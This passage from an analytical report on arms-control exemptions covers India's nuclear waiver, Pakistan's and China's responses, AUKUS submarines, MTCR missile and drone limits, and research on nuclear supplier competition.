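| Third | 2005-06 | 2013 | Possibly the Bush-Singh statement |
| Fourth | 2011 | By January 2015 | The 2008 waiver |

Sokolski described a new production reactor as one of Pakistan's hedges against an Indian build-up that the agreement could make possible. But work on the second reactor began years before Bush and Singh met. Only the fourth clearly came after the waiver, but Defense News' *Fourth Pakistani Reactor Meets Long Term Goal* (2015) presented it as the completion of an older plan.

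Even if Pakistan built its third and fourth reactors because of India's agreement, they account for only roughly a third of its plutonium. IPFM (2015) put the output of each reactor at about 10 kilograms a year. At that rate, the third would have made about 120 kilograms by the start of 2025 and the fourth about 100, out of an estimated national stock of 620 kilograms. Pakistan also had several tonnes of highly enriched uranium, from a programme that dates back to the 1970s.

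Pakistan's arsenal has nevertheless kept pace with India's. SIPRI estimated 170 Pakistani warheads and 190 Indian ones in January 2026. The two countries' rivalry would probably have produced much of this growth anyway. Pakistan developed its short-range Nasr missile, for instance, largely in response to Indian plans for a rapid conventional invasion.

The link to the exemption is clearer in Pakistan's diplomacy. The Conference on Disarmament in Geneva, which works by consensus, had long discussed a treaty to end the production of fissile material, the plutonium and enriched uranium used in bombs. In May 2009 Pakistan joined the other members in accepting a work programme that included negotiations on the treaty, but it then blocked the programme and has refused to let talks begin ever since. NTI's *Pakistan Nuclear Overview* names Pakistan as the only country blocking them. Pakistan's ambassador,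 Zamir Akram, said in 2010 that India's new nuclear agreements would widen the gap between the two countries' stocks, and that a ban on future production would make the gap permanent.

Pakistan had been more flexible before. In April 2006 its ambassador in Washington, Jahangir Karamat, said Pakistan would be "very happy" to join a moratorium on producing fissile material if the United States could arrange one with India. The offer risked little, because India was unlikely to agree. Pakistan had also wanted a treaty to cover existing stocks since the 1990s, and the talks had stalled for years over Chinese and American objections unrelated to India's exemption. Pakistan's objection therefore predated the waiver, which gave Pakistan a stronger reason to act on it and a public justification for doing so.

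Exclusion also limited Pakistan's uranium supply. In *Exploring Uranium Resource Constraints on Fissile Material Production in Pakistan*, Mian, Nayyar and Rajaraman put the country's uranium production at about 40 tonnes a year and noted that sanctions had kept it from importing any for decades. On the assumptions of the 2006 paper, four reactors like the first one at Khushab would use about 50 tonnes a year. Pakistan was asking for a way around this shortage when India escaped its own.

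### China's reactors at Chashma

China gave Pakistan part of what the United States had refused. China had already built one power reactor at Chashma and was building a second when Pakistan announced terms for two more in March 2010. The main contract followed in June. World Nuclear Association's *Nuclear Power in Pakistan* reports that China lent 82 per cent of the $1.9 billion cost at low interest and promised fuel for the life of the plants, which are under IAEA inspection. Chashma's third reactor began supplying electricity in October 2016.

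Pakistan did not meet the suppliers' 1992 condition, since it kept its weapons sites closed to inspectors. But the condition applied only to agreements a supplier made after joining the group. China joined in 2004 and said the new reactors were covered by an agreement it had signed with Pakistan in 2003. American officials disagreed. They said that when China joined, it had listed the second Chashma reactor and some continuing fuel and safety services as its existing commitments, but had not mentioned a third or fourth reactor.

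The American version is more persuasive, because an exception for existing contracts means little if a broad promise of cooperation can cover any future sale. China later sold Pakistan two much larger reactors at Karachi and in 2023 agreed to build a fifth at Chashma, nearly 20 years after it joined the Nuclear Suppliers Group. Other suppliers questioned the sales but never agreed on a response.

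Critics called China's reactor sales to Pakistan a matching exemption because, like India, Pakistan was a nuclear-armed state outside the NPT that could buy foreign reactors while keeping its military sites closed to inspectors. The procedure was very different, however. The United States had obtained a collective decision from the Nuclear Suppliers Group, with Indian commitments attached, while China relied on its own reading of the rules, which needed nobody's permission. After 2008 it was hard for Washington to argue that such a sale was wrong in principle, so it could only object that the group had not approved it.

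China was already supporting Pakistan before India received its exemption. The two countries had been building reactors together since the 1990s, and in 2005 China proposed that any exemption for India also be open to Pakistan. India's exemption may have made it easier for China to continue, but the contracts alone do not show that China would otherwise have stopped.

### Membership bids and the licence status of 2018

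India applied to join the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which had exempted it, in May 2016, and Pakistan applied a week later. India could already buy reactors and fuel under the waiver, but membership would also give it a vote on future rules and a veto over Pakistan's admission.

At a meeting in Seoul in June 2016, China insisted that the group agree on criteria for all states outside the NPT before considering individual applicants. Several other governments also wanted to settle the procedure first. India replied that NPT membership was a factor for the group to consider and not a strict requirement, and pointed out that France had helped found the group long before joining the treaty.

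That December, Rafael Grossi, an Argentine diplomat who had chaired the group, circulated a draft with nine commitments for applicants outside the NPT. It also proposed that a new member from outside the treaty should not block another's admission. Arms control advocates objected that India could claim to have met most of the commitments already, and Pakistan called the formula discriminatory. The group did not adopt it, and both applications remain stalled.

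Consistent criteria would have served Pakistan better than a second decision about India alone. They also suited China, which could delay India's entry without opposing India by name. Many non-proliferation experts had wanted such criteria in 2008, but the criteria had since become a way to obstruct India.

The United States then used its own law to give India some of the benefits of NSG membership. In August 2018 BIS moved India into country group A:5, whose members can receive many sensitive goods under a licence exception called Strategic Trade Authorization. All 36 other countries in A:5 belonged to the NSG. BIS cited India's admission to the other three regimes and its status as a "Major Defense Partner" of the United States. Israel, also outside the NPT, stayed in the less favoured A:6.

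China's veto could keep India out of the NSG, but it had no effect on an American list. The decision also made the list harder for other governments to interpret, because NSG membership had seemed to be required for the best treatment, and the United States had now shown that a sufficiently important partner could get that treatment without it.

### The precedent at the treaty conferences

Members of the NPT meet about every five years to review it. At the 2010 conference, the first after the waiver, non-aligned states called for a complete ban on nuclear transfers to countries outside the treaty. Israel was their main target, but the ban would also have covered India. Iran in particular used India's treatment as evidence of a double standard.

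The states that raised these objections still accepted the 2010 final document, which did not condemn India's exemption and left it in place. The document urged exporters to respect the principles that members had adopted in 1995, including full-scope safeguards as a condition of supply, and called on India, Israel and Pakistan to join the treaty as states without nuclear weapons. By agreeing to it, the suppliers that had approved the waiver endorsed the general rule again.

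The next three conferences failed for other reasons. In 2015 the United States blocked agreement over a proposed conference on a Middle East free of weapons of mass destruction. In 2022 Russia objected to references to the Ukrainian nuclear plant it had occupied. *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (Flatoff and Kimball, 2026) reports that the 2026 conference ended on 22 May without agreement, mainly because of a sentence saying that Iran could never seek, develop or acquire nuclear weapons. The United States insisted on the sentence, but Iran rejected it and wanted the text to condemn American and Israeli attacks on its inspected nuclear sites. The conference president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, did not put the document to a decision.

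Discontent went well beyond Iran. NPT News in Review, a newsletter by disarmament campaigners, recorded that many delegations criticised the draft in their closing remarks. Brazil, Egypt, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and South Africa jointly complained that the nuclear powers had shown too little flexibility. Flatoff and Kimball describe how those powers had worked together to remove specific disarmament commitments, but they do not mention India's exemption in their account of the disputes. In *Cracks in the Foundation of the NPT*, Kimball (2026) found that states still voiced strong support for the treaty but followed through weakly. By then, states without nuclear weapons had more pressing grievances than the 2008 decision, even if it had added to their sense that powerful states bend the rules.

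### Submarines for Australia

In September 2021 Australia, Britain and the United States announced a second large nuclear exception. Under their partnership, AUKUS, Australia would acquire nuclear-powered submarines with conventional weapons. The United States had previously shared this propulsion technology only with Britain. American and British submarines run on weapon-grade uranium, so the plan would give that material to a state that has promised never to build nuclear weapons.

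The NPT forbids nuclear weapons but not nuclear engines. A clause in the standard inspection agreement, usually called paragraph 14, lets a state withdraw nuclear material from normal inspection while it uses the material for a permitted military purpose, provided it first makes an arrangement with the IAEA. No state had used the clause before AUKUS. Unlike India's waiver, the clause is open to every country with the standard agreement. The supply of reactors under AUKUS is selective, because few countries can build a naval reactor and the owners of the technology choose whom to help.

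China was the harshest critic. It said that transferring tonnes of weapon-grade uranium would violate the purpose of the NPT, and that all IAEA members should negotiate the inspection terms, not just Australia and the agency's staff. From November 2021 it had the subject put on the agenda of the IAEA's governing board. China had an obvious strategic interest, since the submarines are meant to help balance its growing navy. In September 2022 it proposed a critical resolution at the IAEA's annual conference but withdrew it for lack of support.

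Indonesia had a better claim to speak as a third state, because submarines travelling from Australia to the South China Sea would probably pass through or near its waters. In a paper for the 2022 review conference, it warned about the precedent, the safety of the reactors and the difficulty of inspecting fuel aboard a submarine. It asked for stronger oversight and open discussion of nuclear naval propulsion in general, not a ban. The draft final document included a mild paragraph on the subject, but the conference did not adopt the document.

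The three partners replied that Australia would receive the fuel in sealed, welded units that it would not need to open during the submarine's life. Australia would not enrich uranium or reprocess spent fuel, and nobody could make a weapon from the fuel without chemical plants that Australia does not have. These are good reasons to think Australia won't build a bomb, but they don't fully answer the concern about precedent, because the next country to use paragraph 14 might enrich its own fuel and have a less reassuring record.

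Brazil has worked on a nuclear-powered submarine since the late 1970s, enriches uranium, and has not accepted an Additional Protocol. It defended naval propulsion as a legitimate use and opened talks with the IAEA in 2022 on special inspection procedures for its fuel. It did not join China's campaign against AUKUS, since doing so could have weakened its own legal position. Brazil argues that its regional inspection agreement with Argentina keeps the material under safeguards throughout. AUKUS may have helped Brazil's case, but it can't have prompted the programme, which began four decades earlier.

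South Korea came closer to asking for the same treatment. Before AUKUS, it had sought American help with nuclear-powered submarines without success. In November 2025 the two governments announced in a joint statement that the United States had approved South Korea's plan to build them. South Korea wanted them mainly because of North Korea's own submarine programme, but after AUKUS the United States could no longer say that it shared such technology only with Britain.

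### What governments said and what they did

No public evidence shows that any state left the NPT because of India's exemption or AUKUS. North Korea announced its withdrawal in January 2003, before either. Iran stopped applying its Additional Protocol in February 2006, between the Bush-Singh statement and India's separation plan, but did so because the IAEA's board had reported it to the UN Security Council. Iran suspended the protocol again in 2021 over American sanctions. Meanwhile, the number of states accepting more inspection under a protocol in force rose from fewer than 90 at the end of 2008 to more than 140.

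The predictions of new weapons programmes have mostly been wrong. In *The very dangerous nuclear deal with India*, Cirincione expected Pakistan and Israel to demand equal treatment, which they did, and suggested that countries such as Japan might reconsider their nuclear options. Japan instead signed a nuclear cooperation agreement with India in 2016, reserving the right to end cooperation if India tested a nuclear weapon. Australia, which had long refused to sell uranium to countries outside the NPT, signed an agreement with India in 2014. Both governments wanted closer ties with India, so the agreements are better evidence of strategic interest than of a belief that the exemption was right.

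Austria, Ireland and New Zealand, the last Western holdouts in 2008, were later among the leading supporters of the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, which 122 states adopted in 2017 over the objections of every nuclear-armed power. They supported it mainly because of the slow pace of disarmament and the humanitarian effects of nuclear weapons. They also stayed in the NPT, which suggests they had lost confidence in the nuclear powers but still valued its limits on everyone else.

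This record does not show that exemptions are harmless. A state that resents an exemption may stay in the NPT because leaving invites sanctions or attack. A secret programme would leave little public evidence, and a government that becomes less willing to accept the next restriction may never say why. Pakistan's behaviour also shows that a state can harm others' interests without breaking any treaty, by blocking one they want.

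Some states responded by negotiating protection for themselves. In 2009, the year after the waiver, the UAE promised in an agreement with the United States not to enrich uranium or reprocess spent fuel on its territory, a stricter condition than India had accepted. In return it obtained an equal-treatment clause, which allowed it to ask to renegotiate if the United States gave better terms to another Middle Eastern state without nuclear weapons.

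## 1987 to 2026: exceptions to missile and drone export limits

The UAE's equal-treatment clause covered only nuclear trade. When the country tried to buy armed American drones in the 2010s, the United States refused, partly because of the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR), whose 1987 limits were designed for nuclear missiles. The UAE bought Chinese drones instead. South Korea and India also faced missile limits but got them relaxed.

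### Why 300 kilometres and 500 kilograms

An American defence working group settled on the payload and range limits in June 1983. *A Marie Kondo Moment for MTCR*, a paper by Tom Karako of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), quotes a history of the negotiations that explains both. A specialist at a US weapons laboratory estimated that the lightest warhead a new nuclear state was likely to build would weigh 450 to 1,000 kilograms. The group based the range limit on Korea, the most compact region where it expected such missiles, because planners there would want to keep launchers well behind the front line and still hit targets well beyond it.

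Missiles and drones that reach both thresholds are in Category I, where the strong presumption of denial applies whatever the buyer's purpose. Under the MTCR's *Guidelines for Transfer*, members may approve a sale on "rare occasions" if the buyer's government gives binding assurances and the exporting government takes responsibility for how the buyer uses the item. They may not export factories for Category I systems at all. Missiles that reach 300 kilometres with a lighter payload are in Category II, and members decide on those exports case by case.

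A seller can't escape Category I by advertising a short range, because the same missile flies further with a lighter warhead. The MTCR's *Equipment, Software and Technology Annex* (2024) therefore has governments consider how far a buyer could trade payload for range. Take an invented rocket that weighs 1,000 kg empty, holds 2,000 kg of fuel and expels its exhaust at 2,300 metres per second. Ignoring air resistance and the pull of gravity during the burn, its top speed and greatest range are roughly:

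speed = exhaust speed × ln(mass at launch ÷ mass after the burn)

range = speed² ÷ 9.81

With a 1,000 kg warhead, the rocket's mass falls from 4,000 to 2,000 kg as it burns its fuel, and it reaches 1,594 metres per second and flies 259 km. With a 500 kg warhead, its mass falls from 3,500 to 1,500 kg, and it reaches 1,949 metres per second and flies 387 km. The maker could honestly sell it as a 259 km missile, but its range with the lighter warhead puts it in Category I.

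The regime made exceptions for allies from the beginning. Members could continue missile cooperation under existing treaties, so the United States went on supplying Britain with Trident missiles for its nuclear submarines. Members also agreed not to sell an item that another member had refused to sell, which stopped buyers from turning to a second member after a refusal. China promised in 1992 to follow the guidelines, but it never joined and took no part in the members' decisions.

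### South Korea, 1979 to 2021

The MTCR restricts members' exports but lets them build missiles for themselves. South Korea tested its first ballistic missile in September 1978, and the next year it agreed separately with Washington to cap the range and payload of its own missiles in return for American missile technology. Yang writes in *South Korea Regains Missile Sovereignty... 'Monster Missile' Emerges* that the United States was worried about an arms race in North-East Asia.

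| Year | Maximum range | Maximum payload | Occasion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1979 | 180 km | 500 kg | Access to American technology |
| 2001 | 300 km | 500 kg | Entry into the MTCR |
| 2012 | 800 km | 500 kg, or more at shorter ranges | North Korean attacks in 2010 and a rocket launch in 2012 |
| 2017 | 800 km | None | North Korea's sixth nuclear test |
| 2021 | None | None | Summit between Presidents Moon and Biden |

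The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *South Korea Missile Overview* describes joining the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR) as a condition of the 2001 revision of South Korea's missile guidelines with the United States. The new limit matched the regime's Category I threshold, as the Carnegie Endowment (2020) noted, although the regime did not require members to keep their own missiles below it. The later revisions had more to do with North Korea than with the MTCR.

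Until July 2020, the guidelines also kept South Korea from developing large solid-fuel space rockets, because the same technology can power a ballistic missile. Asia Business Daily's *Why Did the United States Hold Back Korea So Much?* treats this as interference with the country's rightful autonomy. When Washington lifted the restriction, Moon called for "missile sovereignty", the Arms Control Association reported. Many South Koreans resented the limits, so the country's four decades of compliance are poor evidence that they thought the limits legitimate.

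The limits held back South Korea's ballistic missiles. For 33 years it could not build one with a range above 300 kilometres without breaking its commitment to the United States, its main ally. Soon after the payload cap ended in 2017, it developed and tested the Hyunmoo-4, which Mönch's *Farther, More Precisely* lists with a range of 800 kilometres and a payload of 2,000 kilograms. The guidelines also made cruise missiles more attractive, because after 2001 these could have any range if they carried less than 500 kilograms. South Korea built one with a reported range of 1,500 kilometres.

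After the limits on South Korea's missiles ended in May 2021, North Korea's state news agency published a commentary accusing the United States of "shameful double-dealing". The complaint had some merit, since Washington was condemning the North's missile tests while allowing the South to build longer-range missiles. But the commentary is weak evidence of a security response, because North Korea had already tested an intercontinental missile in 2017, when the South was still under an 800-kilometre range limit.

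China had more reason to worry about the new freedom, because Beijing is about 950 kilometres from Seoul, just beyond the old limit. Yet it objected more loudly to a mention of Taiwan in the same summit's joint statement. South Korea's defence ministry said it had not considered Beijing's opinions, according to the Korea Economic Institute's *Domestic Goals Override Foreign Policy Headwinds*. Japan seems to have made no public protest, although Tokyo could now come within range too. When Japan decided in December 2022 to acquire long-range missiles, it cited China, North Korea and Russia. South Korea's cruise missiles could already reach both capitals, which may explain why neither government objected strongly to the change.

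### India's entry and the BrahMos missile

India joined the MTCR in June 2016, after Italy reportedly blocked its application the year before over a dispute about two Italian marines accused of killing Indian fishermen. India did not have to give up its Agni missiles, one of which can fly more than 5,000 kilometres, whereas South Korea had joined with its missiles limited to a range of 300 kilometres. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, a Washington advocacy group, suggests that India may have wanted membership partly to make its existing long-range missiles look more legitimate.

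Membership also had a practical benefit for India. India and Russia had been developing the BrahMos, a supersonic cruise missile, since 1998. Russia belonged to the regime but India did not, and they gave the missile a range of 290 kilometres. In October 2016, four months after India joined, they agreed to extend the range. India tested a version with a range of about 450 kilometres in March 2017.

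Membership mattered more than the published guidelines suggest. They apply to exports to any destination and contain no exemption for members. A missile that carries a warhead of 200 to 300 kilograms for 450 kilometres would normally fall into Category II, so Russia could have approved its export to a non-member as well. The 290-kilometre figure spared Russia an argument with the other members, and that argument became easier to win once India was one of them. A third state reading only the published rules would have missed this advantage of joining.

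China could block India's entry to the Nuclear Suppliers Group, but it had no vote in the missile regime, whose members had not accepted its 2004 application. *Global Times*, a Chinese state newspaper, wrote in 2016 that the regime had admitted India and refused China, and that the Chinese public had hardly noticed. But that August, China's military newspaper complained that Indian plans to station BrahMos missiles near the border threatened Tibet and Yunnan. The complaint concerned the 290-kilometre version, so the range extension cannot have caused it.

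Pakistan spent that summer campaigning against India's bid for the Nuclear Suppliers Group, where China could help, but it had no similar way to stop India from joining the missile regime. The longer range let India strike more of Pakistan, or fire from further inside its own territory. In May 2025 India fired BrahMos missiles at Pakistani air bases, and three months later Pakistan announced a new rocket force. The fighting explains the new force better than the 2016 decision does, since the older missile could already reach some of the bases, including one near Islamabad.

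### How Gulf states came to buy Chinese drones

The regime's founders put large drones in Category I because a drone can deliver a warhead much as a cruise missile does. The rule caused little trouble until armed drones became useful against insurgents. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-Proposed Missile Technology Control Regime Changes* (2025) names only four foreign buyers of American Category I drones, all members of the regime: Britain, France, Germany and Italy. Defense News' *Strict export regulations may be costing US industry billions in foreign sales* (2018) reported that the United States refused requests from Jordan, Saudi Arabia and the UAE, which then bought comparable aircraft from China. The UAE was also on the American list of countries of missile concern until July 2026.

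The best figures on armed drone deliveries come from SIPRI's arms transfers database. *Trends in International Arms Transfers, 2018* (Wezeman, Fleurant and colleagues, 2019) compares two five-year periods. China exported 10 armed drones to two countries in 2009–13 and 153 to 13 countries in 2014–18. The United States exported three in the first period and five in the second, all to Britain.

The Gulf states kept buying most of their arms from the United States, which supplied 68 per cent of Saudi Arabia's arms imports and 64 per cent of the UAE's in 2014–18, according to the same data. Armed drones made up less than 0.4 per cent of the world's arms transfers in those years. In effect, the two governments hedged by buying from China the one item they could not get from Washington, while still buying almost everything else from the United States and its allies.

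*Key Findings*, from a study of armed drones in the Middle East by RUSI, a London defence institute, found that China's customers all recognised American drones as better, both in performance and in how well they worked with other intelligence systems. They bought Chinese drones to get round American restrictions, and because the Chinese ones were cheaper, arrived sooner and came with few limits on their use. RUSI thought that prestige was a main reason for acquiring armed drones in every country it studied, and that Jordan and Saudi Arabia had little military need for them. Buyers can resent a refusal more when the item would have given them status.

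### Washington rereads the rule

The United States first tried to change the drone rule by agreement. In March 2018 it proposed that members treat drones with a top speed below 800 kilometres an hour as Category II, excluding cruise missiles. The MQ-9 Reaper, the best-known large American drone, cruises at about 370. Members had still not reached consensus after more than two years of talks. In *The New U.S. Policy on UAS Exports*, Ford (2020), then the State Department official in charge of the subject, blamed "foot-dragging by some" members.

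On 24 July 2020 the United States adopted the change on its own. Ford's legal argument was that a government can overcome a presumption, like the presumption of innocence, if it has good enough reasons. The guidelines also leave each decision to the exporting government. Washington could therefore announce in advance that slow drones overcame the presumption, without formally breaking the rule. *U.S. Reinterprets MTCR Rules* (Kimball, 2020) notes that American manufacturers had lobbied for the change for years.

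The speed limit was a published criterion that applied to every buyer, but meeting it only removed the presumption of denial. Officials still judged each sale, and Ford wrote that treaty allies and countries with strong export controls would tend to fare better. A Gulf state now knew that its request was no longer almost hopeless, but it still could not predict whether the United States would approve it.

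President Biden kept the 2020 policy and widened the exception in January 2025, giving officials more freedom to approve any Category I system, including missiles, for selected partners. Deccan Herald's *Biden updates US export control to clear way for commercial space cooperation* reported that India expected the change to help its companies work with American ones in space. In September 2025 the Trump administration went further on drones, saying it would review them like crewed fighter aircraft. *U.S. Reinterprets MTCR Rules to Fast Track Drone Sales* (Kuramitsu, 2025) cites reports that this could allow the sale of more than 100 MQ-9s that Saudi Arabia had requested. The new reading of the rule did not give all friendly states the same access. Ukraine, an American partner at war, had not been getting large drones because Washington feared that Russia might capture the technology.

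Vann Van Diepen, a former State Department official, warned in 2018 that relaxing the rule for drones could make it easier to justify relaxing it for missiles. Karako's paper, written after the September 2025 change, fits that warning. It calls the change "wholly insufficient" and proposes a presumption of approval for missile sales to close allies. Part of American law still uses the old threshold. When the Bureau of Industry and Security eased exports of small drones in August 2026, it kept the tighter controls on any that could carry 500 kilograms for 300 kilometres, according to Steptoe's *Critical Updates to Certain US Export Controls for UAVs*.

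### Did refusal create the rival supplier?

Ford and Karako both argue that American restraint handed the drone market to China, and critics of chip controls now make the same argument about AI chips. The RUSI findings support part of this argument, because buyers who preferred American aircraft went to China when they could not get them. *Who's prone to drone?* (Horowitz, Schwartz and Fuhrmann, 2022) tested the effect of China's entry into the market statistically, using data on which countries pursued and obtained armed drones from 1994 to 2019. Until 2010, whether a country was a democracy made no significant difference to whether it sought or got them. From 2011, non-democracies became significantly more likely to do both, which the study attributes to China's entry.

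That result shows that Chinese supply mattered, but not why China became a supplier. *Wings Along the BRI*, by Alden, Krol and colleagues, attributes the exports largely to China's own defence industry and the reforms that pushed its state-owned companies towards the market. China's total arms exports had already risen by 195 per cent between 2004–08 and 2009–13, before the drone boom. The drones' recipients included Myanmar and Sudan, which were under American arms embargoes and could not have bought Reapers however the United States interpreted the missile rules.

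Buyers refused by the United States accounted for only part of China's drone sales, which puts a rough limit on the argument. CSIS's *Drone Transfers Data*, drawn from SIPRI, puts the UAE's share of Chinese drone sales up to 2018 at 22.1 per cent and Saudi Arabia's at 19.3 per cent. Even if both countries would otherwise have bought only American drones, China would have kept well over half its sales. Losing two rich early customers might still have slowed its progress, since sales paid for development and use in combat showed what needed fixing.

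The missile regime may also explain only part of the refusal. Two of the main Chinese export models, the CH-4 and the Wing Loong II, carry less than 500 kilograms, and the presumption of denial would not have applied to an American drone with a payload that small. In 2013 the UAE bought a smaller American drone, the Predator XP, but only in an unarmed version. Much of the obstacle was therefore the US government's own reluctance to sell armed drones.

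Turkey is a better example of a rival that American refusal helped to create. It wanted armed American drones but could not get them, and RUSI found that Turkey was the only country in the study that openly built its own partly to escape suppliers' restrictions. Turkey has belonged to the MTCR since 1997, but membership did little to limit its sales because its Bayraktar TB2 carries only about 150 kilograms.

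American sales of armed drones stayed rare after the 2020 reinterpretation, so relaxing the rule does not appear to have won back the market. Either buyers had settled on other suppliers or Washington was still slow to approve sales. The Center for a New American Security's *Drone Proliferation Dataset* (2024) counts 69 sales of armed drones by China, Turkey and the United States between 2018 and September 2023. Turkey made 65 per cent of them, China 26 per cent and the United States 8 per cent. China's exports of large drones did eventually decline, but Drone Wars UK's *Armed Drone Proliferation* (2025) attributes this to Turkish competition.

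## What research on nuclear supply predicted about selective access

The argument over whether American refusals created a rival drone supplier resembles an older one about nuclear reactors. For decades, political scientists have debated whether withholding nuclear technology stops weapons programmes, slows them or sends buyers elsewhere. They have good data, because reactors are large, few and hard to hide. But they have mostly studied why states join the NPT and why so few build the bomb, so their findings need some adapting to apply to a state that sees a neighbour get better terms.

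### Why suppliers offer different terms

The nuclear powers could have offered every country the same terms or bargained with each one separately. Verdier (2008), in *Multilateralism, Bilateralism, and Exclusion in the Nuclear Proliferation Regime*, explains why they combined the two and shut some countries out altogether. In Verdier's model, each country without nuclear weapons has a local rival. The intensity of the rivalry, z, is what the country loses if it stays unarmed and the rival does not. Weapons cost c to build. The nuclear powers offer a reward, a, for joining the treaty and threaten a punishment, d, for staying out. A country joins if:

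a ≥ z − c − d

If a country's rivalry is 10, weapons cost 4 and the punishment is 2, the country needs a reward of at least 4 to join. With a rivalry of only 5, it would join without a reward. The nuclear powers must also deter members from cheating, which is harder when inspections are poor. If inspectors miss half of all cheats, the country with a rivalry of 10 must also face a penalty of 8 if caught.

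A uniform treaty has to offer enough to satisfy the most reluctant country that the nuclear powers want to include, so every other member gets more than it needs to join. Separate deals avoid that waste, but each one has to be negotiated. Suppose three countries would join for rewards of 1, 2 and 6. A single treaty would have to give each of them 6, for a total of 18. A treaty worth 2 to each member, with a side deal worth another 4 for the third, would bring the total down to 10, plus the extra negotiation. If a fourth country wanted 50, the nuclear powers would do better to leave it out and punish it. Verdier finds examples of all these treatments. Mexico and Senegal ratified the NPT quickly for its standard benefits, South Korea needed American promises and threats before it ratified, and India, Pakistan and Israel stayed outside the treaty.

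On this account, unequal treatment can be a way to save money rather than a sign of favouritism. A third state may still resent it, since countries with dangerous rivalries get the best terms and countries that are easy to recruit get the standard offer.

Verdier tested the model on up to 157 countries, estimating how quickly each ratified the NPT. A country in an enduring rivalry (at least six military disputes with the same opponent over twenty years) ratified at a rate 41 per cent lower than a similar country without one. A defence guarantee from the United States or the Soviet Union raised the rate by 71 per cent. The number of countries already in the treaty had no noticeable effect, which counts against the idea that states join because others have.

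The security results are less solid than they appear from these figures. They became statistically significant only after Verdier separated out the members of the Rio Pact, a defence treaty between the United States and Latin American countries. Those members ratified more slowly than other countries despite having an American guarantee, and Verdier had no ready explanation for this.

The formula also shows how an exemption for one state could affect others. India's waiver removed much of the punishment for staying outside the NPT. If other governments had expected the same treatment, d would have fallen for them too. In the example above, reducing the punishment from 2 to 0 raises the necessary reward from 4 to 6. Yet there is no public sign that any state left the treaty because of the waiver, so either few governments expected India's treatment or the treaty was worth more to them than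 the minimum needed to keep them in it.

Kaplow (2014) suggests another way for damage to spread. If members comply only when others do, a regime's past record should affect how well they comply later, and Kaplow found strong support for this in data on violations of nuclear rules. But a waiver is not a violation, so India's exemption would do the same damage only if other governments saw it as a breach of the bargain, even though the suppliers followed their own procedure in granting it.

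### Rivals who enforced the rules together

In *Collusion and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime* (2015), Coe and Vaynman argue that the United States and the Soviet Union shared the burden of providing the rewards and punishments. Earlier scholars had described the NPT either as a grand bargain that most countries accepted willingly or as a cartel that the strong imposed on the weak. Coe and Vaynman think the regime needed both willing acceptance and coercion, because the superpowers had the resources to coerce a few states only if most of the others complied without coercion. They support their argument with a game-theoretic model, archival evidence and a data set of how the superpowers reacted when states failed to join the treaty or to comply with it. They conclude that the regime substantially reduced the spread of nuclear weapons, which earlier studies had not found.

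They trace the superpowers' cooperation to bad experiences with France and China, allies that had acquired the bomb. The historian Leopoldo Nuti disputes this in *Article Review Forum 68* (Maddux and Macdonald, 2017), arguing that Moscow worried mainly about West Germany and that both sides wanted to stabilise Europe once each could destroy the other. Julia Macdonald, in the same forum, finds the argument convincing but points out that it describes a world with two superpowers. She asks whether China would share the Soviet Union's interest in enforcement. A January 2026 brief from the Quincy Institute suggests that China would not, describing Russia and China as spoilers of sanctions they once supported.

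An exemption can strain this arrangement in two ways. It may make willing compliance less attractive, leaving more states to coerce, and it may favour one great power's friends over another's, making joint coercion harder. *A More Geopoliticized Nuclear Suppliers Group* (Hibbs, 2017) documents the second problem. American and Soviet officials had an understanding to keep their politics out of the group, but disputes over India brought politics in from the 1990s. By 2015 China was saying it would not back India's membership as long as the United States opposed China's entry into the missile regime.

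### Buyers who can choose between sellers

Buyers gain from competition among suppliers where enforcement is weak. Gheorghe (2019), in *Proliferation and the Logic of the Nuclear Market*, argues that suppliers competing for a sale cut prices, offer better equipment and relax conditions. A government that wants a bomb can then use one supplier's offer to get better terms from another. The great powers can prevent this by organising suppliers into a cartel, but this is harder when there are more great powers and their rivalry is more intense.

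To test the argument, Gheorghe identified the suppliers of 774 research reactors, 671 power reactors and 254 enrichment or reprocessing plants. Seven of the ten countries that have ever had nuclear weapons acquired them by 1974, before the main exporters organised. Two more acquired them between 1975 and 1990. Only North Korea acquired them after the Cold War, and South Africa gave up its weapons in the same period.

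Case studies show how buyers used the competition among suppliers. In 1955, while the United States was arranging to build a research reactor near Bombay, the head of India's nuclear programme, Homi Bhabha, accepted an invitation to Moscow. Indian officials then kept the Americans unsure whether India had reached a deal there. Britain, afraid of falling behind France and the United States, supplied the design for India's first research reactor. The design was better than the French one and gave India more control.

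Romania did the same in the 1960s and 1970s. Canada's offer of reactors was so generous that the head of the Canadian supplier asked, "Are we that desperate?!" In 1978 Romania bought hot cells, shielded chambers in which technicians can separate plutonium from used fuel. The French seller charged much less than its American competitor and wanted less intrusive inspections.

South Korea began seriously trying to buy nuclear technology in the mid-1970s, just as the suppliers were organising. It wanted a reprocessing plant from France and heavy-water reactors from Canada. The United States persuaded France to withdraw in return for compensation, and threatened to stop financing reactors it had already sold to South Korea. Canada threatened to withhold its reactors if the French deal went ahead. South Korea began to back down in January 1976. Gheorghe's later book, *Market of Doom*, extends the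 comparison to countries such as China and Israel, which benefited from the early competition between suppliers, and Brazil and Iraq, which came too late.

Early (2020) thinks a simpler explanation fits the same trend. The NPT and the rules around it grew stronger over time, and suppliers learned from India's 1974 test what was unsafe to sell. Competition, rules and knowledge all changed over the same three periods, so counting the new nuclear powers in each period cannot separate their effects. The case studies are better evidence because they show officials changing their offers in response to rival bids. Early also notes that Gheorghe could not test the prediction that is of most interest now, which is that nuclear weapons will spread faster when several great powers compete.

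Verdier and Gheorghe disagree about the 1980s, partly because they count different things. Verdier treats 1977 to 1991 as a bleak period in which the suppliers were divided and countries ratified the NPT at half the usual rate. Gheorghe considers the suppliers' group highly effective from 1975. Sales of complete enrichment and reprocessing plants did collapse, as Gheorghe found, but the suppliers lost track of the trade in parts, leaving their control list unchanged for thirteen years while Iraq, Libya and others began secret work.

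### What access gives and what denial costs

A favoured country may also turn civilian technology to military use. Fuhrmann (2009) tested this statistically in *Spreading Temptation*, using agreements on peaceful nuclear cooperation. Countries that received civilian help were more likely to pursue nuclear weapons and eventually to acquire them, even if the help was only training for scientists or a power reactor.

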